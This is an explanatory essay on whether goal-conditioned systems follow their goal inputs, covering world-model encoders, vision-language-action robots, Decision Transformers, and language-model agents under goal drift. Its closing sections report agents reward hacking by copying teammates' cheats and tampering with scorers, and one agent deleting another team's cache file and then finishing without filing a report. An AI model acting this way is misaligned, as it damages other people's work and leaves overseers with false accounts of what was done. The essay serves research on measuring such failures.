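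John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) concerns a person's model of the world and a machine's. Wentworth argues that what people value depends on variables in their own model, many of which they infer and never observe directly. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. But ghosts don't exist, so no state of the world satisfies this wish as the person understands it. The problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in the machine's model corresponds to what people care about.

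The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. Suppose the cup in the operator's photograph belonged to her grandmother, and the robot breaks it and puts an identical one in its place. The two cups produce the same image and therefore the same latent vector, so the cost function returns zero. Better training of the image encoder cannot fix this, because the cups differ only in their history. The instruction "put my grandmother's cup by the window" specifies which cup she means, but the robot would still need a record of which cup is which.

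Wentworth has also explored a more hopeful possibility, that different learning systems tend to arrive at similar concepts because the world makes some ways of dividing it up more useful than others. GWM's results fit this for cubes, bananas and boxes "made of paper", though its matching model learned from human descriptions, which helped it match human concepts. Those tests give little evidence about ownership, consent or a fair share, because a camera cannot see them.

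### When the encoder changes

Training an encoder further can cause a small ontological crisis. Suppose the latent vector contains the cup's position and then the arm's, and the stored goal vector is (4, 0). If more training reverses that order, the stored goal is still (4, 0), but it now refers to a scene with the arm at 4 and the cup at 0. The planner would follow it as accurately as before.

LeWM's training objective allows this. If every latent vector rotates in the same way and the predictor adjusts, all distances and the training loss stay the same. Brief further training will usually move the vectors only a little, but a model trained from scratch may arrange them quite differently. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) notes this incompatibility in search systems, where vectors from an old model and an independently trained new one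 do not automatically match.

The simplest protection is to freeze the encoder. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measured the benefit in a related setting, where a language model was trained with an extra reward computed from latent vectors. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of that reward was 43 times as high when the encoder kept learning as when it was frozen.

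If the encoder has to keep learning, engineers can translate vectors between the old space and the new one. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites an adapter for search systems that retains 95% to 99% of the results that a full re-encoding would find. That may be good enough for a search engine, which returns many results. But a robot may have only one goal vector, and an error in it affects everything the robot does.

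It is safer to store the original image or sentence and encode it again after each update. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) does this with an agent's stored behaviours. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) update the encoder while the agent is still pursuing its goal, with one small training step before each new plan. This nearly doubled success with block shapes the model had not trained on. Because AdaJEPA receives the goal as an image, it can encode it again with the updated network.

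Re-encoding the image updates the vector, but the new encoder may register different parts of the picture. For example, from the same image, Hara and Suzuki's standard stacking model locates the lower cube to within about 1 cm and the hand to within about 3 cm, while their model trained on the hand alone has errors of 3.5 cm for the cube and 0.14 cm for the hand. To detect such a change, an engineer could keep photographs of right and wrong outcomes for each goal and check after every update that the right ones still have the lower cost. This covers only the mistakes that someone thought to photograph.

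## Do instruction-taking robots follow the instruction?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The instruction is its goal input, and like any goal-conditioned policy, a VLA has to learn to use that input. Tests from 2026 show that VLAs often carry out a familiar task instead of the one they were given.

Most VLAs start from a vision-language model, a network that has learned to relate pictures to text. The network divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It also turns the words of the instruction into tokens and processes both sets together. Another component uses the result to produce a short series of movements. The robot then takes new images and repeats the process with the same instruction.

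The training data are recordings of people steering the robot through a task, each labelled with an instruction. The network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Training does not separately reward it for using the instruction, so if the images already reveal the task, the network can do well without the instruction.

### Scenes that give away the task

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm and four suites of ten tasks. Researchers usually train a model on demonstrations of the same tasks they test it on, and leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. But *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) points out that each task in the Object suite has its own scene. An arm that always does the task belonging to the scene would get a perfect score there without any instruction. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction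 indicates which one to do.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from three trained models at test time. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called QwenGR00T without instructions and compared it with a normally trained copy. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Average with instruction |
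|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 97.1 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 94.2 |
| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 | 96.9 |
| QwenGR00T, trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 71.4 | 96.5 |

Lian and colleagues found an even smaller gap on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated tabletop tasks. The model without language succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the normal one in 47.8%. A team could not tell from the normal model's score alone whether the model used the instruction.

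These experiments show how much a robot can do without an instruction, but not whether a model trained with instructions follows them. Such a model has rarely or never received an empty instruction, so it may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar. This seems to have happened with SmolVLA, a small model that Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Its success on the Object suite fell from 89.2% to zero without an instruction, although the scene is enough to identify the task. A better test is to give the robot a different instruction that it could carry out in the same scene.

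### A new instruction in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of such tests, LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"). Its 50 tasks pair LIBERO scenes with new instructions, some of which name an object that was only part of the background in training. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot completed the new task, and whether it completed the scene's old task instead.

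π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%. It completed the old training task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, which had the highest LIBERO score of the three, did worst here. It touched the named object in 4.7% of trials, completed the new task in 0.4%, and completed the old one in 78.6%.

A robot could fail a new task because it lacks the skill, so Fang and colleagues also removed the familiar object from 15 of the scenes and kept the new instructions. Averaged across the three models, the gripper then touched the named object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore already do some of these tasks, but the arm had gone to the familiar object instead. Fang and colleagues call this reliance on the scene a "vision shortcut". It does not explain every failure, since 60% of trials still failed with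 the object gone.

Other tests on the Object suite gave similar results. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a policy received instructions that named another object in view. It completed the scene's original task in 97% to 100% of trials and the instructed task in at most 1%. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), four models often lifted the object from training, whether the instruction was new or empty.

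The problem also occurs on physical robots and with instructions to do less. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the arm often also added the banana. In simulation, Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, and it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

### Ten tasks in one scene

The Goal suite provides the best evidence that VLAs do use their instructions, because the scene is the same for all ten tasks. Without an instruction, three of the four models in the table succeeded in about 10% of trials, roughly what a robot would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random. With an instruction, those three succeeded in more than 97% of trials.

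Grant and colleagues found this pattern in other models. GR00T N1.5, a robot model from NVIDIA, fell from 97% to 0% on the Goal suite without its instruction, but only from 93% to 70% on the Object suite. Simple classifiers could also identify the kind of instruction from the models' internal states with over 99% accuracy. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models always encode the instruction, but use it mainly when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

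A robot can use an instruction without understanding it. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) reports on ten tasks in which an arm has to put a particular black bowl on a plate. Deleting the phrase giving the bowl's location reduced completion to 20% or less on four tasks and changed it by no more than 2 percentage points on five. In one of the four, where the bowl is next to a ramekin, the phrase's effect did not come from its meaning. The arm completed the task in 12.8% of trials when the instruction contained a synonym for "ramekin", compared with 70.9% when it contained made-up words instead.

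Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, argue that instructions often work by calling up a memorized movement. In one of their tests, the instruction was to put a plate on a cabinet, and π0.5 put a bowl there, as in its demonstrations. In 381 labelled runs with a changed instruction or scene, the robot repeated the original task 52% of the time. In another 15%, it did a different task it had been trained on, which shows that it had not simply ignored the instruction. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in only 27%. A model with a high score on the Goal suite can therefore tell ten known instructions apart but may still be unable to follow a new one.

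### When "red" means "down"

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (April 2026) describes a test with two objects, one above the other. The instruction identified the target either by position, "top" or "bottom", or by colour, "red" or "blue". The models had seen all the objects and positions in training, though not in these combinations, so they already knew the necessary movements. Guessing would be right half the time.

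GR00T-N1.6 grasped the correct object in every trial with a position word but in only 5% of trials with a colour word. A model that ignored colour words would have scored around 50% overall, so the word must have affected its choice. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement. When the red object was on top, the arm still moved down and took the blue one. Being-H0.5 mostly took the upper object whatever the instruction. It scored 100% for "top" and 95% for "red" (the red object was on top), but only 30% for "bottom" and 45% for "blue".

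GR00T-N1.6's error is one of denotation, like Agent B's when it treated "red" as "the key".

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues found the same fault with object names. They tested six models on five tasks from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the location from the scene's original task, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 trials. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 usually went to where the newly named object had been during training, even though it was no longer there, so a word like "butter" worked more or less as the name of a location.

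In a second test, the instruction stayed the same, but the named object had swapped places with another. Five models closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 trials. π0.5 reached the object in its new position in 42 of 200 trials.

π0.5 had in fact located the moved object. When it processed the object's name, it gave much more weight to the image patches that showed the object's new position. Zhang and colleagues then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction affects the movements. The first passes through the image tokens, which combine the name with what the camera shows. The second leads directly from the instruction to the movements. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The instruction was therefore pulling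 the arm towards the object by one route and towards its old place by the other. With all objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route hardly mattered, and the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this conflict.

### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the trained model unchanged. Counterfactual action guidance (CAG) computes the movement twice, with and without the instruction, and amplifies the difference:

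a_CAG = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω to 1 gives the model's normal movement. The researchers used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

Suppose the familiar object is on the left and the named one is on the right. Without the instruction, the model moves the arm 4 cm to the left (−4). With the instruction, it moves the arm 1 cm to the left (−1). The instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right, which isn't enough to change its direction. Multiplying that shift by ω = 1.5 gives −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the arm moves 0.5 cm to the right. If the model had produced −4 both times, no value of ω would help because there would be no difference to amplify. A very large ω makes the movements less accurate.

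The movement without the instruction can come from the same model with an empty instruction or from a second model trained on images alone. The second option worked better, and on LIBERO-CF it raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 46.3%. Success rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, so nearly four in five new instructions still failed. The robot completed the old task instead in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, presumably because its instructions had so little effect to amplify. Choosing each series of movements took about 1.7 times as long as without CAG.

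On a real arm, CAG raised average success by 17.2 points, with no clear loss on familiar tasks. But one kind of instruction remained difficult. When told to pick up the left of three identical cups, the arm went for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials without CAG and 7 of 10 with it.

Zhang and colleagues independently tested the version with an empty instruction. It raised success on three of the LIBERO-CF suites from 12.3% to 17.9%, but lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. It did not help overall with moved objects, because CAG amplifies every effect of the instruction, including drawing the robot towards an object's old place. In the alphabet soup task, reaches to the moved can fell from 21 to 5 out of 50.

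Their own method measures the effect of each route separately, then strengthens the effect through the image and subtracts the direct effect. On the Object suite with moved targets, it raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell by only 1.5 points. On LIBERO-CF, it reached the named object more often than CAG did, but its success rate of 18.2% was about the same as CAG's.

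### Changing the training

LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, tries to prevent the problem during training. It adds 64 learned tokens to the input, and only the network's output for these tokens goes to the component that produces movements. Each token can draw only on tokens that come before it, so their position determines what they contain. In one pass, they come after the images but before the instruction, which limits them to visual information. In the other, they come after both. The training loss is

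L = 0.7 L_both + 0.3 L_image − 0.1 [log p(instruction | images, tokens) − log p(instruction | images)]

The first two terms measure how well each pass predicts the demonstrated movements. The last term is meant to reward the network when the added tokens carry information about the instruction that the images do not. At run time, the robot uses only the pass with the instruction, so the method does not slow it down.

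Why the method works is less clear than this description suggests. In the paper's implementation, the tokens in the last term come from the image-only pass, so they cannot contain any information about the instruction beyond what is in the images. The training still helps. On SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training recordings, adding the tokens alone raised success from 55.2% to 57.5%, and the full method reached 66.5%. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%.

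Success rates like these are only indirect evidence that a robot follows its instruction. Lian and colleagues' model without language scored near zero on SimplerEnv, but *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which robots could often complete SimplerEnv tasks without instructions. The tests on a physical arm are more informative. After training on four vegetables in the same scene, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and QwenGR00T in 71. With a block in red, a colour left out of training, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and QwenGR00T in 2.

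Chen and colleagues changed the training data instead. They included demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements because the objects are in different places, and trained on matching pairs together. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials, with the same total number of demonstrations. In simulation, π0.5's success after objects swapped places rose from 36% to 59%. A few extra demonstrations can also teach a specific new instruction. In Fang and colleagues' tests on a real arm, two demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket raised success on that task from 0 to 8 out of 10, without CAG.

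None of this ensures that a robot will follow instructions about how to do a task. Park and colleagues collected failed attempts by five models, including LangForce, and retried each with a written correction, such as where to grip the object. The three general-purpose models succeeded in 12.8% of cases with a correction, 11.8% with a deliberately reversed correction, and 28.2% when retried with only a different random seed. LangForce succeeded in 6.0% of cases with a correction and 9.5% with a plain retry, a difference too small to be significant in 84 attempts.

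Standard recordings have one instruction for the whole task, so Park and colleagues wrote new instructions describing the movements in each part. Before training on these, the models moved in the direction given by a correction in 53% of trials, where chance was 50%. Afterward, they did so in about 84%. The researchers then tested the models on tasks that require following the details of an instruction, such as taking a specified path around a transparent barrier. None of the models did so reliably.

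## Do agents given a target score or goal state aim for it?

Obedience is easier to measure when the goal input is a number, because an operator can compare the requested score with the result without interpreting any words. Agents that take a target score often miss it by a wide margin, largely because the target has little influence on their actions. Where chance affects the outcome, asking for a higher score can produce a lower one.

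### The score still to be earned

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed using reward as an input rather than predicting it, as standard reinforcement learning does. The input is a command such as "get this much reward within this much time". The network learns from recorded runs by hindsight relabelling, with a score in place of a goal state. For each recorded state, it receives the reward that the agent went on to collect and the number of steps this took, and learns to predict the action the agent chose.

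Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to the transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their model reads the recent history as a sequence with three tokens per step: the score still to be earned, the state and the action. The score still to be earned, or return-to-go, is

R̂_t = R_target − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_{t−1})

so every reward the agent receives reduces it. In training, R_target is the total score of the recorded run. At deployment, the operator chooses it.

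Suppose the operator asks for 10 points in a run of three steps. One agent follows the target, and the other ignores it and earns 4 points at every step.

| Step | Still to earn (follows target) | Reward | Still to earn (ignores target) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| End | 0 | | −2 | |

A final value of 0 means the agent hit the target exactly. The program in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) also takes the number of steps left as an input, which here would be 3, 2 and 1.

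Chen, Lu and colleagues wrote that their model can generate actions that achieve the desired score. But according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the initial target above the highest possible score to prompt the model to do well. A high score in such a test does not show that the agent would score 50 if asked for 50. Some uses require an agent that can reach a chosen score, such as a video game opponent that has to match the player's skill.

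### Where the target gets lost

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested a Decision Transformer on a simulated four-legged robot. For every target they tried, the score still to be earned fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero, meaning the robot scored well above the target. It behaved like the agent in the table that ignores its target.

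The researchers traced this to the network's attention mechanism. A transformer combines information from its input tokens by giving each one a weight. The weights add up to 1, so a large weight on some tokens leaves little for the others. In the first layer, most of the weight went to the states and very little to the score still to be earned. A small weight does not prove that the target has no effect, because later layers could amplify its influence. However, the results of changing the architecture support the researchers' explanation.

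The redesign takes the scores out of the shared sequence and feeds them back in by two routes. The first is a separate attention step in which the states and actions draw only on the scores, so the weights on the scores add up to 1. The second is a small network that uses the score still to be earned at the current step to rescale and shift each state and action token. In one comparison, removing the second route reduced performance more than removing the first on all four tasks.

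The researchers tried seven targets per task, spread over most of the range of scores in the training data, with the lowest rescaled to 0 and the highest to 100. Over 12 sets of recordings from the physics simulator MuJoCo, the average gap between target and result was 10.8 points, about 45% smaller than the Decision Transformer's 19.5. In four Atari games, the average gap was 21 points, roughly two thirds smaller than the Decision Transformer's 67. The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, but these appear to be the shares of the error that remained. The benefit varied a lot. On one set of recordings of the four-legged robot, the gap fell from 23.2 to 3.5 points, while on one set for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, it fell only from 36.9 to 36.3.

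### Later variants

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares several models based on the Decision Transformer on nine sets of MuJoCo recordings. Two of the models, QT and QCS, use a learned value function to push the model towards better actions. The error in the table is a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Model | Average target error | Average score when aiming high |
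|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76 |
| Tanaka and colleagues' redesign | 18.6 | not available for all nine |
| QT | 34.2 | 90 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 90 |
| Q-Align DT (Yang and Zhang) | 9.0 | 95 |

QT and QCS score higher than the Decision Transformer but follow the target less closely, because their value functions push them towards the best action regardless of the target. On HalfCheetah, many of the models behaved almost the same for every target.

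The redesign by Tanaka and colleagues did worse in these tests than in its original paper. On one set of HalfCheetah recordings, its error was 50.2, compared with 1.8 originally. The two papers used different methods to choose targets and calculate error, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that the improvement depends on the test conditions.

Q-Align DT trains the model to respond to changes in the target. The training program raises or lowers the target by a random amount and checks the estimated value of the action the model then chooses. It penalizes the model if that value moves in the opposite direction to the target. Q-Align DT's error was less than half the Decision Transformer's, and it also got the highest scores, so following the target did not reduce performance in these tasks. Yang and Zhang could also use the target score to set HalfCheetah's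 running speed in a task the model had not trained on. It scored −142 there, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer (closer to zero is better).

Targets are also harder to hit when few training runs ended near them. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the best runs from the training data, and the Decision Transformer often missed its target in the ranges with few examples. Their own model generates several candidate actions and picks the one whose estimated value is closest to the target. This reduced the error on all three tasks in one test, including from 28.6 to 12.0 on a two-legged walker. But in a maze example, targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced scores of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2, so the agent was accurate at the highest target but far overshot the lowest.

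### A target as a safety budget

Scoring too many points is usually harmless, but the same kind of input can also hold a safety limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer takes two targets, a reward R to earn and a cost G that the agent may incur, for example through unsafe actions. Both count down during the run:

R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t and G_{t+1} = G_t − g_t

Users typically set the cost input, G, to the safety limit. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) plots the actual cost of trained policies against G. On some tasks the policies exceeded the limit, on others they stayed far below it, and on others they did either, depending on the value of G. An operator who reads "20" in the cost input therefore cannot assume that the agent will keep its cost to 20.

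Their remedy adjusts the two targets at deployment without changing the trained policy. A statistical model learns from trial runs how the actual reward and cost depend on the targets, and the program cautiously searches for targets that earn a high reward while keeping the cost within the limit. Under the paper's assumptions, the cost stays within the limit with high probability. But the operator might have to enter a cost target of 12 to get an actual cost of 20. The input would still control the cost, but a reader would need the statistical model to know what cost a given target would produce.

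### Asking for luck

Even a network that follows its target perfectly can fail when chance affects the score. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always scores 5. The gamble scores 10 one time in five and otherwise 0, so it averages 2. The training data contain 50 runs of each action. Ten runs scored 10, and all ten were gambles.

The network learns how often each action preceded each score, which follows from Bayes' rule:

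P(action | score) = P(action) × P(score | action) / P(score)

For the gamble and a score of 10, this is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1. An agent asked for 10 therefore always gambles and averages 2 points, while an agent asked for 5 takes the safe action and gets 5. More training data would not change this, because the network has already learned the pattern exactly. The problem is that the operator means "choose the action that will get 10 points", but the network treats the number as a description of runs that happened to end with 10. Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that an agent imitating successful runs copies their actions but cannot reproduce the luck that helped them succeed.

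*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) includes a version of Connect Four with the same trap. The agent moves first and can always win by playing perfectly to the end. It can also win quickly by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column, but the opponent rarely fails to block this. Recorded wins can include both kinds, and a quick win doesn't show how often the quick route fails.

The problem disappears if the agent's actions fully determine the outcome. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proves that the agent also comes close to its target in nearly deterministic environments, provided the training data cover that target. The bound on the shortfall includes a term εH², where H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point, and ε is the chance of an unexpected outcome at each step. For 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the term is 10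 points out of a possible 100. For ε = 0.01, it is 100 points, so the bound no longer rules out any shortfall.

Russo shows that a different definition of success avoids this problem. The training program labels each run a success with a probability proportional to its score, instead of selecting runs above a threshold. In the example, a score of 10 always counts as a success, a score of 5 counts half the time and a score of 0 never does. On average, this gives 25 successes for the safe action and 10 for the gamble. An agent that imitates the successes takes the safe action 71% of the time and averages about 4.1 points, up from 3.5 in the training data. Russo proves that imitating these successes exactly cannot make a policy worse, though the gain may be tiny. With two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing the better one.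 The operator also can no longer request a particular score.

### Distant goals and nearby ones

Policies that receive a goal state can also learn to rely on it less than they should. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on relabelled goals at different distances, mainly for a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. At test time, a planner with perfect knowledge of the task gave each policy a series of nearby subgoals, so no policy had to work out a long route. Policies trained on more distant goals were still worse at reaching the nearby ones. The decline was severe with imitation learning and milder with reinforcement learning.

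This happens because a distant goal gives less information about the next action. If a recorded run ends with three cubes in place, the arm could have moved them in any of six orders, so the final arrangement does not show which cube it moved first. A state from a few steps later would show this. The researchers prove that, once the current state is known, a more distant future state never gives more information about the current action than a nearer one. A network trained mostly on distant goals therefore gains less from using the goal input.

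Zhou and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the chosen action changed after small changes to the goal and to the current state. Policies trained on more distant goals responded less to the goal and more to the state, even when the goal was close. Mixing in unrelated states as goals had a similar effect, so distance was not the only cause. Policies trained on some distant goals could still do well if nearby goals were common enough in training.

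Their remedy is to train a teacher policy on nearby goals only, then train the main policy to match how the teacher's actions respond to changes in the state. This also made the main policy more sensitive to its goal, although the training did not directly target that sensitivity. Success rose from 4% to 30% on tasks with three cubes, but only from 0% to 3% with four.

### Reversing the direction

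Swaminathan and colleagues tested more directly whether their policies follow the goal input, which gives the goal's direction and distance in a learned space. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated wheeled robot reached its goal in 45.8% of runs. When the researchers reversed the direction but kept the distance, starting positions and trained network the same, success fell to 0.2%. In a puck-pushing task, it fell from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often.

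These policies depend on the direction they receive, but the fall in success does not show that the robot went where the reversed direction pointed. A direction of zero also reduced success substantially, so some of the drop could come from giving the network an unfamiliar combination of inputs, as may have happened when researchers removed the instructions from robots.

A further experiment with a simpler simulated agent addresses this doubt. The researchers replaced the final goal with another target and compared the actions the policy chose. When the new target was a midpoint on the shortest route to the goal, the action stayed largely the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79 (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). When the new target was off the route but as far from the start as the midpoint, the similarity was −0.07, so the policy's action did depend on where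 the target was.

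## Is a language model agent's written task a goal input?

A language model agent receives its objective as ordinary text, such as "move these records to the new database and keep the tests passing". This text fits the definition of a goal input because it has a designated place and is meant to hold the objective. It is also the most widely used goal input today. Anyone can read it, and people with access can change it in seconds.

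A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold, which lets it use tools. The sequence, or context, usually begins with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's role and standing rules. The user's request follows. In a longer project, the agent may also open a task file in the project folder that lists what to do. The model writes an action, such as a command, and the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

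After a few hours of work, the task may account for only a few hundred of the 100,000 tokens in the agent's context. Markers separate the developer's text from the user's and from the output of tools, but all of it passes through the same network. How much weight the model gives each kind of text depends on its training, so its obedience is learned, like that of a robot that takes written instructions.

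### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the agent had a budget and used tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks served the assigned goal and others served a competing goal, in this example profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

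The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure: news of the fund's struggles or its competitors' success, emails from unhappy stakeholders and employees, distracting technical questions, and favourable news once the agent had started to drift. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal. The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

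When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 steps. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The messages most effective at causing drift appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. For example, an email might argue that higher returns would help pension funds.

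Agents had more trouble when the prompt told them to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 of these runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Agents were also more likely to keep the old stocks than to buy more.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one equally long, meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was not the main reason for it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. The agents seem to have imitated the replies in their own history, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If it is right, an agent's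 own history can weaken the effect of its goal input.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025 and a more explicit prompt. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, no model drifted noticeably in 30 steps of pressure.

They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had a newer model take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting in the same direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to bring the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Anyone who hands a long job from a cheap model to a better one could run into this problem.

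The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. After the same kind of takeover, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Many people would prefer an agent that disobeyed this prompt, but obedience measures how well the text controls the agent, whether the text is good or bad.

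Another experiment is the closest equivalent to changing Agent B's colour input. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. An operator who read "minimize emissions" in the system prompt during those failed runs would have been wrong about the agent's goal, because it was still maximizing profit.

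Obedience in one test did not predict obedience in another. Menon and colleagues also gave agents a profit goal in the system prompt and an emissions goal in the user's first message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often. The Gemini models, which had responded well to the edit, mostly followed the user. An agent's written task can consist of several conflicting texts, so the reader has to know which one the model will follow.

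Text from other agents can have an even stronger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In the first round, with no submissions to see, 33% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

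The instructions may have contributed to the 33%, because they said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and an agent could conclude that its task was to pass the tests. They don't explain the rest. In the experiments on rejection, only the label on the cheat changed, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

### What the agent takes the words to mean

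The meaning of a written goal still depends on the model interpreting it, even though a sentence seems to need less interpretation than a goal vector. In the fund, GPT-5-mini often fell short of its goal when the prompt didn't state that the agent's budget included the stocks it already held. Once the prompt stated this, the model followed the goal consistently. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the vaguer wording had left the model unsure or had let it act on its own preferences.

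A gap in a task's wording can lead an agent to do serious damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a build cache, a store of reusable software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent did free up space, but the person who wrote the task presumably meant space that nobody needed and thought this too obvious to mention.

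### The same tasks, twenty models

The build-cache task comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table shows 9 of the 20 models.

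| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

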